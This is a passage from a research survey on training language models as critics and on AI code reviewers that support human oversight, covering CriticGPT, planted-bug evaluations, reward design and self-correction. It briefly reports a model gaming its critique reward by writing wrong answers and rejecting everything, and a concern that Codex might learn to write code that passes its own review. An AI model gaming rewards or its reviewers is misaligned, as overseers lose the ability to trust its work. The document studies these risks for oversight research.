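| Qwen2.5-3B | 13.3 | 21.7 | 40.4 | 43.2 | 63.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 48.3 | 56.7 | 59.3 | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 14.3 | 20.1 | 37.9 | 40.6 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38.3 | 43.4 | 53.8 | 56.0 | 70.9 | 74.9 |

Training on critique alone made every model better at solving problems. In most models, the improvement was between a quarter and a third of what generation training produced, and in Qwen2.5-7B it was 44%. The copies trained on both critique and generation did best at both. However, the copies trained on the same questions with different amounts of computation. Yang and colleagues note that joint training takes longer to converge, so some of its advantage may come from the extra computation.

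The study's "critique accuracy" is the share of correct verdicts, so it measures discrimination. Half of the test answers were correct, so guessing would score 50%, and the smallest model did only a little better. An appendix adds a score that also depends on whether the critique led to a correct revision. Joint training did better on this score too, but only slightly in the 3B model (0.729 against 0.710).

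The study doesn't report, even in the appendix, how often the models gave correct verdicts before reinforcement learning or after generation-only training. Those scores matter most for testing whether the two abilities are separable. Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.6% after joint training, which would be about normal for a model of its skill if the generation-only copy scored 78%, but would put its discrimination well ahead of that copy's if the copy scored only 65%.

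### How critique training teaches a model to answer

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) includes a training example that shows why learning to critique can also improve answers. The question is how mitosis, a form of cell division, helps to sustain life. The answer includes the claim that mitosis generates eggs and sperm, and GPT-4o's critique corrects this by attributing them to a different process, meiosis. A model that learns to write this critique also learns a fact it needs to answer the question.

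Wang and colleagues trained three 7-billion-parameter models on 50,000 critiques like this one and no answers. They then asked the models to solve mathematics problems without any critique. Average accuracy on six benchmarks rose from 37.8% to 57.1% for Qwen2.5-Math, from 37.4% to 48.6% for Qwen2.5, and from 20.3% to 27.5% for DeepSeek-Math. They trained other copies to imitate answers instead, and the best of these reached 50.4%, 38.2% and 24.0%, respectively.

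GPT-4o was stronger than the models in training, but its knowledge alone doesn't seem to explain the gains. The copies that imitated GPT-4o's own answers to the same questions could draw on that knowledge too, and they did worse. Longer training texts weren't the main reason either, since short critiques still brought Qwen2.5-Math to 55.2%. The critiques helped even though about a fifth of a sample of 50 contained mistakes.

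In these experiments, adding answers to the training data lowered accuracy. Qwen2.5-Math fell from 57.1% to 54.8% when 50,000 high-quality answers were mixed in, and to 51.6% when it was trained on them after the critiques. Joint training did help in Yang and colleagues' experiments, where the model learned from rewards for its own attempts instead of imitating text from another source.

Wang and colleagues did not score the trained models' critiques directly, but the best model scored slightly lower when it critiqued and redid its own answers than when it simply answered. In one case, the critique rejected the correct answer that four bowls and four glasses make 16 possible pairings. Critique training may therefore have improved these models more as solvers than as critics.

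In *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had reasoning models critique their own answers, then trained them on the critiques that reached the right verdict, without using a stronger model as a teacher. Average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 58.5% to 61.7% in a model with 7 billion parameters and from 68.1% to 69.8% in one with 14 billion. Two models with 1.5 billion parameters gained half a percentage point or less. All four models did slightly worse when trained on their own right answers instead.

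These gains are much smaller than the ones from GPT-4o's critiques. The teacher may have mattered a lot after all, or reasoning models may have less to learn from critiques because they already check their work. The study also reports that the models' reflection became more effective, as measured by the share of reflective phrases that occur in correct answers. That share tends to rise whenever accuracy does, so it isn't separate evidence of better critique.

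### What earns a critic its reward

How much critique training improves critique, discrimination or generation depends partly on the reward. The simplest option is to reward correct verdicts, which requires only an answer key and trains discrimination directly. But because a guess is right half the time, many critiques with faulty reasons also earn the full reward.

The mix of answers matters too. If a share $q$ of the answers are right, and the critic accepts right answers with probability $P_1$ and rejects wrong ones with probability $P_2$, the average reward in the scheme of Yang and colleagues is

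$$0.7\,\bigl[q P_1 + (1-q) P_2\bigr]$$

Early in the training of Qwen2.5-7B, only about 10% of its answers were right. An increase in the share of wrong answers it rejected would have raised the reward nine times as much as an equal increase in the share of right answers it accepted, pushing the model towards rejecting everything. To prevent this, the researchers stored equal numbers of right and wrong answers. When they picked answers at random instead, the share of correct verdicts fell from 78.6% to 74.9%, and the share of problems solved fell from 59.3% to 57.3%.

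Critique training can make a model's answers worse. In one version, Yang and colleagues rewarded only critiques, while the model kept writing new answers to critique. The model appeared to take the shortcut of writing wrong answers and then calling every answer wrong. Using a fixed set of answers avoided the problem.

Developers can instead reward a critic when the generator's revised answer is right. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for programming with a 32-billion-parameter critic. They first trained the critic to imitate critiques that a model had written with access to test results. This raised its F1 score for verdicts from 61.2 to 68.6, but the share of revised programs that passed all their tests was 8.4%, the same as with the untrained critic. Revisions based on the trained critic's advice fixed 3.5% of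 programs and broke 3.0%.

Reinforcement learning on the revision reward then raised the pass rate to 11.8%, mostly because the critic's advice broke fewer working programs. The verdict score hardly changed, at 69.1. Verdicts and useful advice can therefore improve separately. Xie and colleagues tested only programs written by a fixed generator, so the result doesn't show whether the critic also became a better programmer.

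*Critique-RL* examines what goes wrong when reward depends only on the revised answer. Its first experiments used a 3-billion-parameter critic and school mathematics problems. When rewarded for each correct revision, the critic became too cautious, preserving correct answers but seldom getting wrong ones fixed. The generator's first answers were correct about two-thirds of the time, so a critic that approved everything would have earned about two-thirds of the maximum reward.

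A second version rewarded the improvement over the original answer, with much the same result. This makes sense, because the critique can't change the original answer, so subtracting that answer's score doesn't change which critiques rank highest. A third version gave a reward of 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one and only 0.2 for keeping a right answer right. The critic then became too aggressive, since attacking a right answer put little reward at risk. Under all three rewards, the critic got better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

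*Critique-RL* addressed this by rewarding verdicts first and adding the revision reward later. The table shows results for the 3-billion-parameter critic on MATH, a set of competition problems. Without a critic, the generator got 36.9% right.

| What the critic learned from | Right verdicts | Right answers after revision |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 66.5% | 44.2% |
| Reward for right revisions | 69.3% | 46.1% |
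| Reward for right verdicts | 78.7% | 45.9% |
| Verdict reward, then both rewards | 82.8% | 48.6% |

The verdict reward improved verdicts by 12 points and revisions by less than 2. The two skills still overlap, because when the researchers supplied the verdicts from an answer key, so that only the advice mattered, the critic trained on verdicts gave the most useful advice. *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page* (2026) found a similar pattern with a 9-billion-parameter model that builds websites. The verdict reward did better on one benchmark and the revision reward on another, but combining the two in stages worked better than either alone.

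None of these rewards directly checks the flaw that the critic states. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces one that does. For a biography, the critic names a claim that is probably false, and a program checks it against Wikipedia. For code, the critic names a test that the program will probably fail, and the computer runs it. The critic earns 1 and the generator 0 if the check confirms the flaw, and the reverse if it doesn't.

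This reward comes closest to training critique itself, because the critic gets no reward for a vague complaint or a correct guess about the verdict. But it gets the same reward for finding a trivial error as for finding a serious one, and none for recognising that an answer has no flaws. The method also needs a reliable way to confirm each flaw. OpenAI had dealt with this for CriticGPT by training it on code in which people had inserted bugs.

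Wu and colleagues trained the generator against the critic, so better critique led directly to better answers. In eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, the share of correct claims rose from 65% to 89%. A method that checked every claim reached 87% but needed more than five times as many checks. A developer could prevent this spillover by training the critic in the same way but keeping its findings out of the generator's training.

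Other designs build generation into the critic. In *PhyCritic*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a critic for questions about physical scenes, such as what a cook should do next after putting a tray in the oven. The model first practised answering such questions. Later, it had to write its own answer before comparing two others, and it was rewarded for both its answer and its verdict. As one would expect, it improved at both judging and solving. A developer who wanted critique to develop ahead of generation would have to avoid this design, even if it produces better critics.

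Some developers have another model grade the critique. Wang, Song and colleagues used GPT-4o to score their models' reflections on criteria including whether they were truthful, specific and constructive. The clearest gain after this training was again in the model's answers, with the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rising from 61.7% to 65.1%. A reward like this could favour well-explained critiques over bare verdicts, but only if the grader can distinguish real flaws from merely plausible ones.

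### Comparing models that solve equally well

Chen and colleagues' experiments on self-verification provide the scores missing from the study by Yang and colleagues, though again only for verdicts. They trained one copy of each Qwen2.5 model to solve mathematics problems and another only to say whether its own solutions were right. The table gives both copies' scores, in percent, for solving problems and for judging another model's solutions.

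| Model | Solved, generation training | Solved, verification training | Right verdicts before | Right verdicts, generation training | Right verdicts, verification training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2 | 21.7 | 45.6 | 46.0 | 62.3 |
| 3B | 28.5 | 29.5 | 59.8 | 55.2 | 65.7 |
| 7B | 38.9 | 38.4 | 64.5 | 68.8 | 69.5 |

The two copies of each model solved about the same share of problems, so the difference between their verdict scores is a rough estimate of the lead. That difference was 16.4 points in the smallest model, 10.5 in the middle one and 0.7 in the largest. The smallest model started below the 50% expected from guessing, so part of its gain may have come from learning how to do the task at all.

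The results of Yang and colleagues also suggest that generation training helps judgement more in larger models. Adding it to critique training improved verdicts by 2.2 to 2.6 points in their two smaller models, and by 4.0 to 4.8 points in the three with 7 or 8 billion parameters. This may be because larger models learn to check their work while they practise solving problems. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, solutions from the generation-trained 7B model were almost three times as long as those from the 1.5B model, though length alone doesn't show that a model is checking its work.

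Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to verify improves solving, but that learning to solve doesn't improve verification to a similar degree. The claim about verification holds for their two smaller models but not for the largest, whose verdicts improved almost as much with generation training as with verification training. The claim about solving has some support from a test on 1,545 problems, in which models had to continue solutions containing planted mistakes. The verification-trained model recovered from the mistakes more often than the generation-trained one. It also solved problems with shorter solutions, about a quarter as long in the 7B model.

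However, verification training may have matched generation training partly because neither improved the models much. When the 1.5B model took a majority vote among 32 answers on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, it got 52.2% right before training, 54.2% after generation training and 55.2% after verification training. Yang and colleagues mostly started from models with no training in following instructions. Generation training improved those models far more than it improved the 1.5B model, and critique training did not come close to matching it.

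Chen and colleagues also tried training verification first. After 400 steps of verification and 600 of generation, the three models solved 21.6%, 29.1% and 38.7% of problems, about as many as after 1,000 steps of generation alone. These figures don't show whether the models kept their lead in verification after the generation training, which is what matters for developing critique first. The models solved the most problems when training alternated between the two (22.7%, 29.4% and 40.3%).

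On this evidence, discrimination is partly separable from generation in models with up to 3 billion parameters and barely separable at 7 billion. Nobody has run the same test on written critique. Studies that reward critics for useful advice or confirmed flaws measure changes in a generator's answers, but not how much the critic's own answers improve during training. Apart from the 32-billion-parameter code critic, the models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and most of the work was on mathematics. Three sizes of one model family are too few to predict results for the much larger models at leading AI companies, but the trend so far gives little reason to expect that extra training on verdicts would make those models much better at judging answers than at generating them.

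## Critic models that help people find flaws in summaries and code

The training experiments scored critics on their verdicts or on a generator's next draft, so nobody had to read the critiques. A critic is useful for oversight if people find more real flaws with its help than without it. OpenAI tested this first on summaries and then on code, and several companies now use code critics every day.

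### Six ways to review a summary

In 2022 Saunders and colleagues asked contractors to list as many flaws as they could find in three kinds of summaries of long passages. The largest model wrote the first kind. A contractor wrote the second kind honestly and the third to mislead, giving each misleading summary a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Contractors reviewed each kind with and without help, which made six conditions. Six people worked on each question, one per condition, and none of them had seen the passage before.

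For help, contractors received a list of eight critiques written by the largest model. The system removed duplicates and sorted the rest by the model's own helpfulness scores. Clicking on a critique copied it into the contractor's list, where they could change the wording. Contractors reworded only 15.3% of the critiques they used.

With help from a critic model, people found about 50% more flaws, and the number rose for all three kinds of summary. They took only slightly longer, mainly because they had more to write down. Most of the extra flaws were minor, but people also found more major and critical ones. The most common complaint was that a summary left something out.

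Someone who sees eight complaints may accept false ones, so a longer list of flaws doesn't prove that the review was better. The people who wrote the misleading summaries had recorded the flaws they planted, so they checked whether the reviews found them. They also judged whether the reviewers' critiques were valid. In the table, the first two rows cover the model's summaries and the other three cover the misleading ones.

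| Measure | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries in which people found a flaw | 54% | 78% |
| Average rating out of 7 | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Planted flaws found | 27% | 45% |
| Critiques judged valid | 73% | 71% |
| Valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |

The share of critiques that were valid was about the same in both conditions, so people were not just accepting whatever the model suggested. Both figures for planted flaws have a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the 18-point difference is about 2.5 times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is uncertain. Even with help, people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

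In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike credits William Saunders with the idea of planting flaws and recommends it as a general way to measure scalable oversight. If a task is too hard for people to judge, there is usually no answer key to check their judgments against. But a researcher who deliberately makes a real answer worse knows at least one of its flaws and can test whether people find it with and without help. Leike acknowledges that planted flaws may look different from a model's own mistakes. A critic might then learn to recognise signs of tampering instead of the flaw itself. The people who planted flaws in the summaries may also have chosen ones that were easy to find.

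Christiano, who had worked with the OpenAI team, called the study probably the best published example of AI helping people evaluate AI output in a realistic setting. But he thought the critiques helped only a little, and that the study did not yet convincingly show that the approach would work for alignment in practice. He considered the planted flaws the cleanest evidence. He would have liked to know whether critiques help people rate AI summaries faster and more accurately, with accuracy judged by others who had read the passage carefully, but the effect was so small that measuring it clearly would have taken a huge amount of human time.

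Christiano also picked examples at random. In one, the model had summarised the main facts about a sports tournament, and it criticised the summary for not naming the winners. The criticism is true, but a reader might prefer the shorter summary. In the other, a misleading summary stated that soldiers had come to take a character's mother, and the critique correctly pointed out that they had taken her father. The reviewer who had no help also found this flaw.

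### Training CriticGPT with planted bugs

Two years later, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI described CriticGPT in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and a program written in reply, then comments on specific lines. It learned through RLHF, unlike the 2022 models, which learned by imitating human critiques. Its training also used real requests to ChatGPT.

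First, contractors planted bugs in ChatGPT's programs. In one example, a user wanted a Python function that makes a list of n empty lists. ChatGPT had correctly written `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, which creates n separate empty lists. The contractor changed this to `[[]] * n`. Both versions print the same result, but the second creates one list and refers to it n times. If n is 3 and the user adds 5 to the first list, the result is `[[5], [5], [5]]` instead of `[[5], [], []]`. The contractor then described the bug as if they had found it in a review, writing that a change to any element would affect all the lists.

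The bugs had to be subtle. Contractors had access to an existing critic and were supposed to use only bugs that it missed in at least one of three attempts.

Next, the contractor compared four critiques of the altered program, three from models and one that was the contractor's own description. The contractor rated from 1 to 7 whether each critique had caught the planted bug, missed other serious problems, reported a fake problem or included a nitpick, such as that the name `n_lists` is not very descriptive. The contractor also rated each critique's overall quality. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model on these overall ratings, then used it to train the critic.

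Planted bugs make critiques much easier to rate. Without them, contractors have to judge obscure claims about unfamiliar code, and they may overlook the same bugs as the critic. McAleese and colleagues found that contractors agreed more often about which critique was better when they had a description of a known bug. Critics trained without planted bugs also did much worse on a test graded by GPT-4.

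The last step is a search that runs each time the critic reviews a program. The system forces the critic to quote a piece of the program, samples four possible continuations and keeps the best two. It then forces another quotation and repeats the process. After four rounds it has 28 candidate critiques, and it chooses the one with the highest value of

$$R + \lambda h$$

where $R$ is the reward model's score, $h$ is the number of passages the critique comments on, and $\lambda$ is a number that the developer sets. Suppose that a critique with one comment has a reward score of 2.0 and one with four comments has a score of 1.4. If $\lambda$ is 0.1, the totals are 2.1 and 1.8, and the short critique wins. If $\lambda$ is 0.3, they are 2.3 and 2.6, and the long one wins. A developer can therefore make the critic more or less thorough without training it again.

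### What CriticGPT caught

McAleese and colleagues tested CriticGPT on planted bugs and on natural errors, which ChatGPT had made and a contractor had already noticed. Other contractors compared critiques without knowing their source. They preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time for natural errors and more than 80% of the time for planted bugs.

CriticGPT also caught far more planted bugs than the paid reviewers. These reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and to a lesser extent because they didn't know some libraries and some bugs were very hard to spot. The researchers expect that some people could beat the models, but these reviewers were typical of the contractors who help train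 ChatGPT.

To estimate the value of training in critique, the researchers compared trained critics of different sizes with ChatGPT models that were only prompted to critique. They extended the trend and estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT did without the search. This is a rough extrapolation beyond the largest model they tested, and it is based on the kind of bug that CriticGPT was trained on.

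The comparison is also some of the best evidence that written critique can develop ahead of generation. CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same version of GPT-4, and CriticGPT became the better critic even though ChatGPT received more training. However, McAleese and colleagues did not report how well CriticGPT writes programs, so we don't know how far its critique is ahead of its generation. The gap may also be smaller than the results on planted bugs suggest, because CriticGPT without the search was sometimes less thorough than ChatGPT on natural errors. It had learned to ignore kinds of error that contractors rarely planted.

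Another experiment ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which contained no code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without critiques, the ratings were similarly low only 6% of the time.

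The 24% covers only the answers that CriticGPT flagged, so it doesn't mean that people found four times as many flaws with help. If CriticGPT flagged a quarter of all answers, for example, people would have confirmed problems in 6% of the total, the same as without critiques. They would still have saved time by looking at only a quarter of the answers. Some reviewers may also have lowered their ratings because a critique persuaded them of a problem that wasn't real.

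McAleese and colleagues also trained discriminators to tell whether someone had tampered with a program, hoping to measure the discriminator-critique gap. But the discriminators' scores did not predict the critics' performance well. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. The discriminators evidently missed some of what the models could detect, so McAleese and colleagues left measuring the gap to future work.

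### Catching more bugs or raising fewer false alarms

A critic's precision is the share of its reported flaws that are real, and its recall is the share of real flaws it reports. CriticGPT caught more bugs when it made more comments, but the longer critiques contained more nitpicks and hallucinated flaws.

CriticGPT can find a real bug and raise an unnecessary objection in the same critique. In one example, a user asked ChatGPT for a function that opens files only if they are in a folder called "/safedir". The function checked whether the file's location began with those letters, and CriticGPT flagged that this would also allow files in a folder such as "/safedir-old". But it also criticized the function for opening files only for reading, although the user had not asked to write to them.

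CriticGPT did better on this trade-off with a person's help. Contractors could edit its draft critiques, and they often deleted comments but less often added any. The edited critiques were about as thorough as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer hallucinated flaws. On natural errors, CriticGPT alone could not match this combination at any search setting. People working alone reported the fewest false flaws but missed more real ones.

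Suppose a program has eight flaws and a critic reports ten problems, six of them real. Its precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. At a more cautious setting, the critic might report only five problems, four of them real, which raises precision to 80% but lowers recall to 50%. If a person instead checks the ten reports and deletes three of the four false ones, precision rises to 86% and recall stays at 75%. This works as long as people can tell which reports are false.

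Contractors preferred the teams' critiques to those of unaided people in 60% of cases. They preferred CriticGPT's own critiques to those of unaided people at least as often, even though CriticGPT alone raised more false alarms than the teams did. McAleese and colleagues don't know which balance of thoroughness and false alarms is best for RLHF. To find out, they would have to collect new ratings and train a new model for each setting, which would be too expensive.

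### The limits of the CriticGPT experiments

The programs were short and each planted bug was in one place, whereas bugs in large programs often depend on code in several files. The contractors' bugs were also more severe on average and harder to spot than ChatGPT's own. The natural errors were more realistic, but a person had already noticed each one. Neither test therefore measured how often CriticGPT catches natural errors that people overlook, which is where reviewers most need help.

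One experiment came closer to this. Contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a right and a wrong solution to a difficult programming problem, without running the code. Critiques from an early critic made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computation, since they had to sample many solutions to get a correct one but the critic wrote only one critique of each.

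OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) does not test whether critiques lead to a better model. It assumes that if contractors catch more bugs, RLHF will produce a model that writes better code. This could fail if the critic keeps making the same mistake, because the reward model would then learn it. The paper acknowledges that trainers sometimes gave wrong ratings after reading about hallucinated flaws.

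### Code reviewers in daily use

Programmers usually submit a change to a shared program as a pull request, which colleagues review before it becomes part of the program. Several AI companies now have a model review pull requests as well.

Trębacz and colleagues at OpenAI tested GPT-5 as a code reviewer. When it saw only the changed lines, it found many important problems but raised many false alarms. When it could also read the whole codebase and run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Further training in code review reduced incorrect and unimportant comments. By October 2025, OpenAI's reviewer was handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company.

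Inside the company, authors change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This rate differs from precision because authors may ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. Experienced engineers whom OpenAI hired to grade the comments also found it hard to tell which were correct. Confirming a reported bug can take work even for the person who wrote the code. In a talk, Trębacz described several comments on her own code that she first thought were wrong, and she discovered that the reviewer was right only after an hour of investigation.

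OpenAI uses the same model, Codex, to write and review code, so its critic is not ahead of its generator. Trębacz and colleagues expect Codex to improve at both tasks in parallel. They hope oversight will still work because finding a mistake usually takes less computation than writing a correct program. In one test, the reviewer found a large share of known serious problems using a small fraction of the computation spent writing the code.

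Some signs suggest that code written by Codex is harder to review than human code. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote alone. Authors act on 46% of these comments, compared with 53% of those on human code. When Trębacz and colleagues reduced the reviewer's computation, its recall fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. They still consider the reviewer similarly effective on both, but they are watching for the possibility that Codex learns to write code that passes its own review.

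Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes a more expensive design. A team of AI agents looks for bugs in parallel, tries to confirm each one and ranks the results by severity. Anthropic uses it on nearly every pull request, but a person still has to approve the change. The share of pull requests that receive substantive comments has risen from 16% to 54% since it was introduced. It once found that a routine-looking one-line change would have stopped users from logging in to a service, and the engineer said they would not have caught this alone. Reviews take about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25 on average, and InfoQ (2026) reported that some developers doubted whether this was practical for teams with many pull requests.

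According to Anthropic, engineers mark fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect. The true rate of false alarms could be higher if engineers leave some wrong findings unmarked. The figure also doesn't measure how many bugs the system misses.

Meta's first AI reviewer seems to have been much less useful. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,000 of its comments with those of Meta's engineers. Only 25.5% of the AI comments were about correctness, compared with 44.4% of the human ones, and 2.0% were about security, compared with 19.1%. The AI commented much more often on best practices and design.

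This comparison is unfair to the AI, because the human sample included only comments that had led to a change in the code, while the AI sample also included comments that had not. When Maddila and colleagues looked only at AI comments that engineers had acted on, 46.1% were about correctness and 20.1% about security. Much of the difference may therefore come from AI comments that engineers ignored.

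They also tested the reviewer on 208 changes with known problems. Only 3.6% of its findings matched a problem that a human reviewer had raised. A newer tool, which picks out the few places that most need attention, reached 10.8%. These figures probably understate precision, because a real bug that the human reviewers had missed counted as a false alarm.

### How many real bugs they catch

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft built CRBugBench, a test based on bugs that people had confirmed and fixed (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*). Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs in its 1,000 open-source tasks, and the rest were found only after the faulty code had been merged. Each AI reviewer could explore the codebase as it stood at the time, without being told there was a bug. Three other models judged whether its comments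 identified the known bug.

Claude Opus 5, the best model in the test, identified the known bug within its first five comments in 71.9% of cases. Opus 4.6, from about five months earlier, did so in 47.7%. The table averages the results for the two kinds of bug.

| Model | Comments per review | Bug named in first comment | Bug named in first five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.3 | 36% | 48% |
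| GPT-5.4 | 2.5 | 36% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.8 | 39% | 58% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1 | 37% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 6.3 | 42% | 72% |

Opus 5 also wrote almost three times as many comments as Opus 4.6. Judged by the first comment alone, it was only 6 points better, so much of its advantage came from reporting more problems. McAleese and colleagues saw the same trade-off with CriticGPT, between catching more bugs and raising more false alarms, but CRBugBench measures only the bugs caught. Each task has only one known bug, so the benchmark can't show whether the other comments describe further real bugs or are false alarms.

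The reviewers did up to 25.5% worse on 800 tasks from two large private codebases. Fewer of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines, but this explained only about a fifth of the difference. Some of the rest may be due to unfamiliar code, since the open-source programs were probably in the models' training data and the private ones were not. In some failures, a model had relied on a misleading description of the change. This would be a serious weakness when reviewing code from a deceptive AI system.

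Older and smaller models do much worse. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested nine reviewers on 174 changes to open-source Python programs. The best, which used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5 mini, found about a third of the known bugs. The models' age is one reason for the low score, and another is probably that most of the reviewers worked from the changed lines and could not explore the codebase.

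Gemini Code Assist, Google's commercial code reviewer, found only 8.1% of the known bugs, even though AI judges rated 78% of its comments as useful. A company that tracks only whether programmers like the comments could therefore overlook how many bugs its reviewer misses. The usefulness ratings are also uncertain. When three expert developers labelled a sample of 60 comments from another reviewer, agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 48% to 75%.

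Open-source programmers seem less easily convinced by AI code reviews than programmers at AI companies. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that open-source programmers adopted 16.6% of code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. The difference may reflect how much programmers trust AI reviewers as well as the quality of the suggestions.

### What help does to human reviewers

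People and AI reviewers tend to find different problems. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT repeated only 10% of the improvements that human reviewers had suggested. On CRBugBench, AI reviewers were better than people at finding severe bugs but worse at noticing code that would be hard to maintain.

Yang and colleagues estimate that people and Opus 5 together would catch 82.1% of the bugs in their test. By design, people had caught half of the bugs. Opus 5 found 64.2% of the other half, which adds 32.1 percentage points. The estimate assumes that people would search just as carefully with an AI review in front of them.

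*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) suggests that AI reviews might not help people find serious flaws in code. In its experiment, 29 developers reviewed small programs with planted problems, each reviewing one program alone and another starting from a review by GPT-4. With the AI review, they kept 89% of the problems it reported and mostly looked at the places it mentioned. They found a larger number of minor problems than when they worked alone, but not a larger number of serious ones.

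The AI reviews also didn't save developers time. In a third condition, developers received a review that listed every planted problem and was presented as AI-written. Even then, they took as long as when they worked alone, because they had to understand each comment and check it against the code. Current AI reviewers find far more serious bugs than GPT-4 did, so they would probably help more with those bugs. But better critiques alone may not stop people from neglecting the parts of a program that the AI didn't mention.

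*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Those who used AI for reviews did not find it easier to keep up with the number of pull requests, which may be partly because developers with the most to review are more likely to turn to AI. Among those asked, 71% said they now pay more attention to a change's design and purpose, and interviews suggested that AI makes this possible by dealing with low-level problems. But developers also worried about relying on AI too much.

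Meta already lets some engineers skip review by a colleague. If its AI tools find that a change does what the engineer intended and that nothing in it needs attention, the engineer can confirm that it is correct and add it to the program. Maddila and colleagues report no defects traced to these changes so far, but 0.33% of them were later reversed, compared with 0.17% of ordinary changes. The engineers had volunteered for the trial and only some changes qualified, so the difference may have causes other than the skipped review.

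## Whether critique makes a model's own answers better

A critique can help a person review a model's answer, and it can also be given to the model to revise that answer. Usually, a model answers a question, the same model or another one critiques the answer, and the first model writes a new version with the critique in its prompt. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no outside information, such as test results or an answer key.

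### Repaired and spoiled answers

Revision can turn wrong answers into right ones, but it can also do the reverse. Suppose that a share $a$ of first answers is right, and that revision spoils a share $b$ of the right answers and repairs a share $c$ of the wrong ones. The final accuracy is

$$a(1-b) + (1-a)c$$

Revision helps only if the gain, $(1-a)c$, is larger than the loss, $ab$, which means that

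$$\frac{c}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}$$

For example, if a model starts at 80% accuracy, then spoils 5% of its right answers and repairs 15% of its wrong ones, its accuracy falls to 0.76 + 0.03 = 79%. It is three times as likely to repair a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it has four times as many right answers as wrong ones. With the same rates, a model that starts at 50% would rise to 55%.

More rounds don't change this. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats the chances of repairing and spoiling an answer to a given question as fixed, and derives that accuracy approaches

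$$\frac{c}{b+c}$$

In the example this limit is 75%. The model that starts at 80% falls to 79%, then 78.2%, and continues towards the limit, while the one that starts at 50% rises towards it.

Both rates depend on the critic. Suppose a critic objects to 60% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, and half of the objections in each group lead the model to repair or spoil the answer. Then $c$ is 30%, $b$ is 5%, and a model's accuracy rises from 80% to 82%. If the critic objects to 20% of right answers instead, $b$ doubles and accuracy falls from 80% to 78%. A critic that objects to too many right answers can therefore lower accuracy even if it finds most of the errors.

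### Early results

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues had models refine their own summaries. To protect good summaries, they kept a new version only if the model's discriminator preferred it to the old one. Refinement improved the largest models' summaries but helped small models little or not at all. Without the discriminator check, small models did especially badly when they revised from a critique.

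Critiques worked better than a plain request for an improved summary only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. This method took about as much computation as writing eight new summaries and keeping the best, and the results were about as good. Writing eight refinements without a critique and keeping the best seemed to work better than either method, though the results were noisy.

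A year later, Madaan and colleagues reported large gains from Self-Refine, a method in which one model repeatedly answers, critiques and revises. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) credits Self-Refine with formalising this loop. In one Self-Refine test, a model had to write a text using every concept on a list, and self-correction raised its score from 44.0 to 67.0.

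Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated this test with the same prompts and found a smaller gain, from 53.0 to 61.1. They noticed that the feedback prompt explained the task better than the first prompt. When they put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first answers scored 81.8, and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

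Huang and colleagues then tested self-correction on reasoning. The table shows the percentage of right answers before revision and after two rounds.

| Model | School mathematics, before | After | Common-sense questions, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 | 74.7 | 75.8 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 | 89.0 | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 83.0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 62.0 | 36.5 | 64.0 | 36.5 |

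Earlier studies had found gains on the same kinds of question because they used the answer key to stop revising once an answer was right. This sets $b$ to zero, so accuracy can't fall. GPT-3.5's accuracy in mathematics rose from 75.9% to 84.3% this way, but the method requires knowing the correct answer in advance, which makes the model's answer unnecessary.

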